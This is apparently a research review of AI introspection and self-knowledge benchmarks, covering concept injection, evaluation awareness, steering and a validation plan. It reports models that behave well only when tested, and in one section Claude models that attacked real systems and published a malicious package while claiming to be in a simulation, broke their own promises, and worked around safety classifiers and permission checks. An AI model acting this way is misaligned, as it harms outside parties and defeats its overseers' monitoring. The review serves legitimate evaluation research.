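*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, a paper from December 2025, suggests that a model might be more sensitive to the strength of an injected concept than to which concept it is. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B matched Claude under Lindsey's procedure, naming injected concepts about 20% of the time. But its performance collapsed when it had to pick the concept from a list or when the researchers reworded the question. It was much better at judging an injection's strength, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

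The threshold rule, which uses only the norm of the hidden states, could also do this with three thresholds instead of one, and it would still contain no information about bread. This doesn't prove that Llama uses the norm, but an explanation based on introspection should predict something that the norm doesn't.

### Evidence of more than an alarm

Some findings are harder to explain this way. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Kulveit and three co-authors injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked, the model denied that anything had been injected. But the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden states into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last, showed clear signs of detection in the middle layers that faded before the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection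 in AI might work, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

The informative prompt was also present in the control trials, so a general push towards "yes" would have raised false positives there. The prompt may still have made the model more likely to answer "yes" whenever it was disturbed.

The same study measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The measure is mutual information,

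> I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where x is the injected concept, y is the one the model picks out, and the sum covers every pair. If the model always says "apple", I is 0. If it is always right and the nine concepts are equally common, I is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The informative prompt raised it from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, which is about a third of the maximum. One bit is enough to halve the number of equally likely candidates.

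So the answers depend on the content of the injection, and a warning light or a norm detector couldn't produce such answers. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the model may not have recognised anything. Injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in general, and this alone would lead the model to pick it from a list. A researcher could test this by asking the model to pick a concept that someone else is thinking of. If it chose "bread" just as often, picking "bread" from the list wouldn't be evidence of introspection.

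Lederman and Mahowald found similar hidden signals in the larger models they tested. Even when the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without one. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered the ratio. Models may therefore detect many more injections than they report.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-authored, proposes how that could happen in open models. Soon after the injected layer, some features of the hidden states respond to disturbances in many different directions. They then suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". If the suppression is too weak, the model still gives that default answer. Later, largely separate parts of the network name the concept, which is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

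This mechanism is more sophisticated than comparing one norm with a threshold. Because the pathway is specific to this kind of report, a general push towards "yes" is also a less plausible explanation. But a pathway that responds to disturbances in many directions is still a kind of anomaly detector. This evidence doesn't settle whether it represents a disturbance *as* a disturbance in the model's own processing, which Singh and colleagues require.

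### Thoughts, text and intentions

Some of Lindsey's other experiments don't depend on a model claiming that it noticed an injection. In one, the model read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into the hidden states for the sentence's tokens. The model then either repeated the sentence or said what word came to mind. All the models could do both at rates well above chance, so the injection hadn't simply replaced the text with a hallucination about the injected concept. This is a useful control, though a model could name the word just because the injection made that word likely.

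Another experiment tested whether a model would introspect without being told to. Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of "bread" into the hidden states for the sentence before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim that it had said the word on purpose, and it made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

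If the model judged its reply only by rereading the conversation, the injection should have made no difference, because the text was the same. The model seems to have compared the reply with a record of what it had been about to say. This is arguably better evidence than the main experiment, since the model was using the information for an ordinary purpose. But a simpler process might be responsible, such as a circuit that checks whether a word fits the hidden states before it without representing those states as intentions. The effect was also strongest in an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

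*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents evidence that models have a small, privileged set of internal representations that they can report, adjust on request and use for reasoning, while most of their processing is automatic. If this is right, it would make sense that models, like people, report some internal states and not others. But a concept that a model is ready to talk about could still be a thought about the world, so a tester would need to find out whether the model can also tell that it is having the thought.

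### Tests that outsiders can't run

In much of the December 2026 review, Shiller reran these experiments on a wide range of open models. Many models deny having mental states, probably because developers trained them to, and Shiller examined how these denials affect the results. A model might notice an injection and still say "no" because it has learned that an AI assistant has no thoughts to inject. Shiller also tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. In Shiller's view, the success of these explanations generally undermines the case for introspection in language models, at least for anyone who doesn't already expect current training methods to produce it.

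The review lacks the most plausible candidates because injecting a concept requires access to a model's hidden states, and companies such as Anthropic don't give outsiders that access to their best models. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the gaslight trials on the Claude models that Lindsey had tested, and Lederman and Mahowald couldn't ask those models about hands or cows. The failures of open models therefore don't show that Claude would fail. But Claude's 20% success rate is a poor reason to think it is different, because open models can match that rate and still fail the stricter tests. Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers inside the companies to demonstrate the difference.

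## What would show that a self-knowledge score matters for safety

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone settles whether it can introspect. A self-knowledge score might influence that decision by supporting either of two claims:

- This model may act differently when someone tests it.
- People can rely on what this model reports about itself.

The claims need different evidence. If a trivial program gets the same score, that is a serious problem for the claim about self-reports, but it may hardly matter for the claim about tests.

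### A cheap route can still be dangerous

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel. This made the test results worthless, even though nobody thinks the cars were aware of being tested.

A language model that recognises tests by their answer options could mislead its developer by behaving well only in tests, even though relying on such a simple cue would undermine the claim that the model is aware of anything. The danger is limited because a model that relies on layout should treat a realistic test like real use. The developer can therefore learn something about how the model behaves in real use by making the tests more realistic.

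To establish the risk, the developer needs both a high score for recognising tests and evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises one. A model could recognise tests without changing its behaviour, just as a waiter may spot the restaurant critic and still be equally polite to everyone.

Developers sometimes act without that evidence. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic didn't trust them to show what it would do in a real situation. This caution seems reasonable even if the model had only learned to recognise the plots, since the scenarios were all variants of three stories.

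How a model arrives at its answer matters much more for self-reports, because developers want to rely on them where nobody has checked the answer. A self-description that depends on causal bypassing may be right in every case the developer checks but wrong in a new one.

Wrongly trusting a model's account of itself can also do more harm than wrongly suspecting that the model recognises tests. The first mistake may lead a developer to release a model with a harmful habit, while the second wastes some effort on better tests. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence before trusting the account.

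### What the score adds to general ability

Suppose a researcher gives 30 models a test of evaluation awareness and calls the score S. The researcher also measures each model's general ability, A, and a safety outcome, O, which is how much less the model misbehaves when its prompt says that it is in a test. These are the correlations, which are invented:

> S with O: 0.60
>
> S with A: 0.90
>
> A with O: 0.65

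A correlation of 0.60 with a safety outcome looks impressive. But S and O would correlate at 0.90 × 0.65 = 0.585 even if general ability were the only thing connecting them. The partial correlation measures what remains after removing the effect of ability:

> r(S,O given A) = [r(S,O) − r(S,A) × r(A,O)] / √{[1 − r(S,A)²] × [1 − r(A,O)²]}
>
> = (0.60 − 0.585) / √(0.19 × 0.5775)
>
> = 0.015 / 0.331
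>
> = 0.05

Ability alone accounts for 42.3% of the variation in the outcome, and adding the awareness score raises this to 42.4%, so the score has almost no incremental validity. If the awareness score had correlated with ability at only 0.50, its partial correlation with the outcome would have been 0.42, and the two measures together would have accounted for about 52% of the variation.

With only 30 models, the 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.33 to 0.41, so the researcher can't rule out that the score is useful. The researcher could also wrongly conclude that it is useful. If the ability test is poor, the awareness score may partly measure ability that the test misses, and so seem to add information beyond ability.

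The risk is no smaller when the score adds nothing to the prediction. In this example, the more capable models still change their behaviour most when told about a test, but the developer can predict which models will do so without a special benchmark.

Real safety benchmarks often have this problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models ability scores by combining 12 ordinary benchmarks, weighted so that the combined scores varied as much as possible between models. They correlated the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer.

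| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless choices in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

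The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general ability than ability tests usually do with one another. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

In this sample, scores correlated with ability on ethics tests of what models knew, but not on tests of how they behaved. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. Still, it is a reason to suspect self-knowledge tests, because most of them measure what a model knows. The models in the study are now old, so the exact figures may differ for newer ones, but anyone with current scores can repeat the calculation.

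One of the results is about self-knowledge directly. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration and found that one, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while the other, root mean square calibration error, correlated with it at only 0.201. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score is the average of

> (p − y)²

where p is the model's confidence in its answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. One that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet the more accurate model looks much better. The Brier score is useful for comparing ways to adjust one model's confidence, but a developer who uses it to compare different models could easily mistake better answers for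 better self-knowledge.

A good self-knowledge score has to predict something as well as have a low correlation with ability, since a list of random numbers would also have a low correlation.

### Turning evaluation awareness down

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an experimenter can try to alter the recognition without changing the test. The usual method is to subtract a direction associated with being tested from the model's hidden states during a safety test, and count how often the model misbehaves. If it misbehaves more often than it does without the subtraction, recognising the test may have been preventing some misbehaviour.

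Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers got some directions from pairs of prompts that described the same scenario once as fictional and once as real. They got others from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many features, some of which were more active in evaluations. Subtracting these directions made the model mention tests less often.

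The experiment on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used directions for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and pretending to share its developer's values. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, weakening them made the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even then, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without steering. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger but still modest.

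Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions tests much more often than its predecessors and that its hidden states largely separate evaluations from real use. It also reports "only modest behavioral effects" of evaluation awareness so far. If that is right, the ability to recognise tests is growing faster than its effect on behaviour.

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness in open reasoning models could also affect whether they complied with harmful requests. Such an effect could plausibly go either way. A model that recognises a test might refuse because it thinks someone is checking, or comply because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

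All these results depend on the steering changing evaluation awareness and little else. The UK AI Security Institute checked this on GLM-5, an open model, using the test in which a model can blackmail an engineer. gentic.news reported that steering along unrelated directions, including one about where to put things on shelves, changed the blackmail rate as much as steering along directions for evaluation awareness did.

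gentic.news takes this to mean that unrelated directions are no longer a safe control. It seems more natural to say that the control worked. Suppose that subtracting an awareness direction raises the blackmail rate from 10% to 16%, and that subtracting twenty unrelated directions of the same size changes it by anything from −5 to +7 percentage points (these figures are invented). A rise of 6 points is then no evidence that awareness had been restraining the model. It might have been, but the experiment is too noisy to show it. One or two control directions wouldn't have revealed how noisy it was.

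Steering can also be too weak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that outputs a marker highly sensitive to whether the prompt suggests an evaluation. Adding a line to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero on every dataset. Saying that it was deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Steering the hidden states worked less well than these prompts.

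If the same is true of Claude, a modest effect of steering could mean that most of the awareness remained. Steering harder is risky because, as Heidari and colleagues note, strong steering can degrade a model's general performance. A damaged model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests.

In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark had a much clearer effect on Fable 5.2's cheating than steering had on Claude models' misbehaviour. But a line that mentions a test of agent behaviour may also give the model a hint about what the tester wants. The most convincing result would be that prompts and steering changed behaviour in the same way, while unrelated prompts and directions of similar strength had no effect.

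### When the simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Most research on evaluation awareness concerns models that recognise a test and behave well because of it. In these incidents, models mistook real use for part of a test and did harm.

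The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite mounting evidence that it wasn't. It wrote that the library's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

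Mythos 5 could interpret such evidence correctly. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real after 1% of its actions, described it as simulated after 72%, and did not address whether it was real after 27%. The comparison slightly favours the copies, because the researchers asked them directly. But the model usually took a position during the incident, and that position was nearly always wrong.

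A test that used isolated pieces of evidence would therefore have given Mythos 5 a good score for situational awareness. Although the score would have accurately reflected what the model could work out, it would have poorly predicted what the model would do 1,000 steps into a task.

The researchers also edited the evidence in front of the model and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

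So the model's statements about its situation could change greatly while its behaviour stayed the same. A benchmark that scored only those statements would have recorded a big improvement in awareness.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, responded to information about permission but not to further evidence that its target was real. It had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. Adding proof that the business had existed for years made no difference. Adding a notice that forbade access cut the rate of further action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining action was only reading. A stronger note from the operator stopped all further action.

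Hsu and Arnesen's similar finding about the purpose of an evaluation also suggests that researchers should find out which fact about its situation a model acts on before they build a benchmark around such a fact.

The incidents also provide mostly discouraging evidence about self-reports. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when the question was a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

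An internal research model gave answers that may have been honest but were not useful. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. A developer relying on its promise to leave real systems alone would also have needed to know how bad it was at recognising them.

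Relying on such statements had already misled people and software. In July, Anthropic gave a first account of the events in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their own statements alone. One of its automated monitors had the same problem, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

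This evidence comes from a few very long transcripts, and other language models graded much of it. The reruns also started from records in which the model was already behaving badly, which may have encouraged it to continue. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the conversation, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Anthropic then tried to reproduce the behaviour in a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct in the simulation. The experiment therefore can't show what the newer models would do on the real internet, where the same belief would be false.

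### Abilities that a prompt fails to bring out

A low score can also mislead, because a model may have an ability that the test doesn't bring out. Examples are Mythos 5's 1% and the model in *Latent Introspection*, which reported an injected concept far more often when its prompt explained how introspection might work.

Underestimating how well a model recognises tests is much worse than underestimating how reliable its self-reports are. The first error may lead the developer to trust good behaviour that wouldn't last outside tests, while the second deprives the developer of a useful tool.

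Low scores often have mundane causes. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They suggest testing that skill separately and letting the model retry. A model's size may also matter. *Interim Research Report* repeated some of the work by Betley and colleagues on models that describe their own tendencies, using Gemma 3. It couldn't reproduce their finding that a model can tell when it has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. The report suggests that the original result might have been luck or that Gemma 3 might be too small, but one failed replication can't show which explanation is right.

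Trying many prompts makes a test less likely to understate a model's self-knowledge, but reporting only the best score can overstate it. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a program that guesses will score 50% on average. If a researcher tries 20 prompts and reports the best result, that result will average about 59%. Researchers should choose the prompt using one set of questions and report the score on another.

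A leading question can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. After Opus 4.7 said that it had permission to enter the company's system, the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company. The model conceded every time that it had no permission. It may have had the information all along without using it, but a model that gives in whenever it is challenged would also concede every time. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to ask the same questions in cases where the model did have permission.

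Fine-tuning is a stronger way to bring out an ability, but the results are even harder to interpret because the training may teach the model something new. Binder and colleagues' comparison helps detect this. If a second model with the same training answers questions about the first model as well as the first model does, the answers probably came from the training examples.

### A validation plan

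The following steps run roughly from cheap to expensive.

1. *Write the simplest program that passes.* The designer should publish it alongside the benchmark. If it gets a good score, the designer should either change the test or claim less for it.
2. *Run the baselines.* An input-only classifier and an outside observer should get the same public information as the tested model. The observer should be a similar model with as many examples to learn from, and the result to report is the tested model's lead over it.
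3. *Measure the same thing by a second method.* The new method should not share the format of the original, so that a trick which works on one fails on the other. If the original asks a model questions, the second might use its choices or its hidden states.
4. *Predict behaviour that nobody has looked at yet.* The researcher should write down the predictions in advance, include general ability as a rival predictor, and choose behaviour that matters for safety.
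5. *Intervene.* The researcher should change the state or tendency that the score is supposed to reflect, and check that both the score and the behaviour change as predicted. Many unrelated changes of the same size should have much less effect.
6. *Train a copy of the model on the benchmark and test it again.* If the score rises and the model does no better at steps 3 to 5, the score no longer measures what it did.

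The second method at step 3 also needs validating. Natural language autoencoders, which turn hidden states into English, are an attractive choice because they don't require the model to answer a question. But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* began training one with entirely implausible statements about what a model might be thinking. After training, it reconstructed the hidden states nearly as accurately as a normal autoencoder, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

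Step 6 is necessary because developers tend to improve whatever they measure. Ulurmak and Kurban see this problem in benchmarks and training rewards, where a number can keep improving after it stops tracking its target. Self-reports are especially vulnerable to this problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the concern Mythos 5.1 expresses most often in welfare interviews is that its self-reports may not be valid, since it may give positive answers only because of its training. This concern is reasonable, but it may equally be a product of training.

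A benchmark can be useful without passing all six steps. If it is meant to show that a model may act differently when tested, steps 4 and 5 matter most, and a failure at step 1 is tolerable. A benchmark should pass all six if it is used to justify relying on self-reports about things nobody can check.

The table shows how the main kinds of test have done so far. A dash means no clear result, and "partly" covers everything from a strong but narrow success to a weak one.

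| Kind of test | 1. Simple program | 2. Baselines | 3. Second method | 4. Unseen behaviour | 5. Intervention | 6. Retest after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising tests | No | No | No | – | Partly | – |
| Judging confidence | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Predicting one's own behaviour | No | Partly | No | Barely | Partly | Partly |
| Describing one's own tendencies | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
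| Reporting internal states | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – |

The word "barely" refers to the weak correlation that *Strangers to Themselves* still found after accounting for other models' behaviour. The word "partly" for describing tendencies at step 5 rests mostly on Atkinson and colleagues' pairs of faithful and unfaithful models, whose preferences were simple and harmless.

Step 4 is hard because the behaviour developers worry about most is rare. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it examined. At that rate, a researcher would need at least 100,000 responses from real use to expect ten cases. Finding out whether a self-knowledge score predicts them would take many times more responses, which only the developers have.
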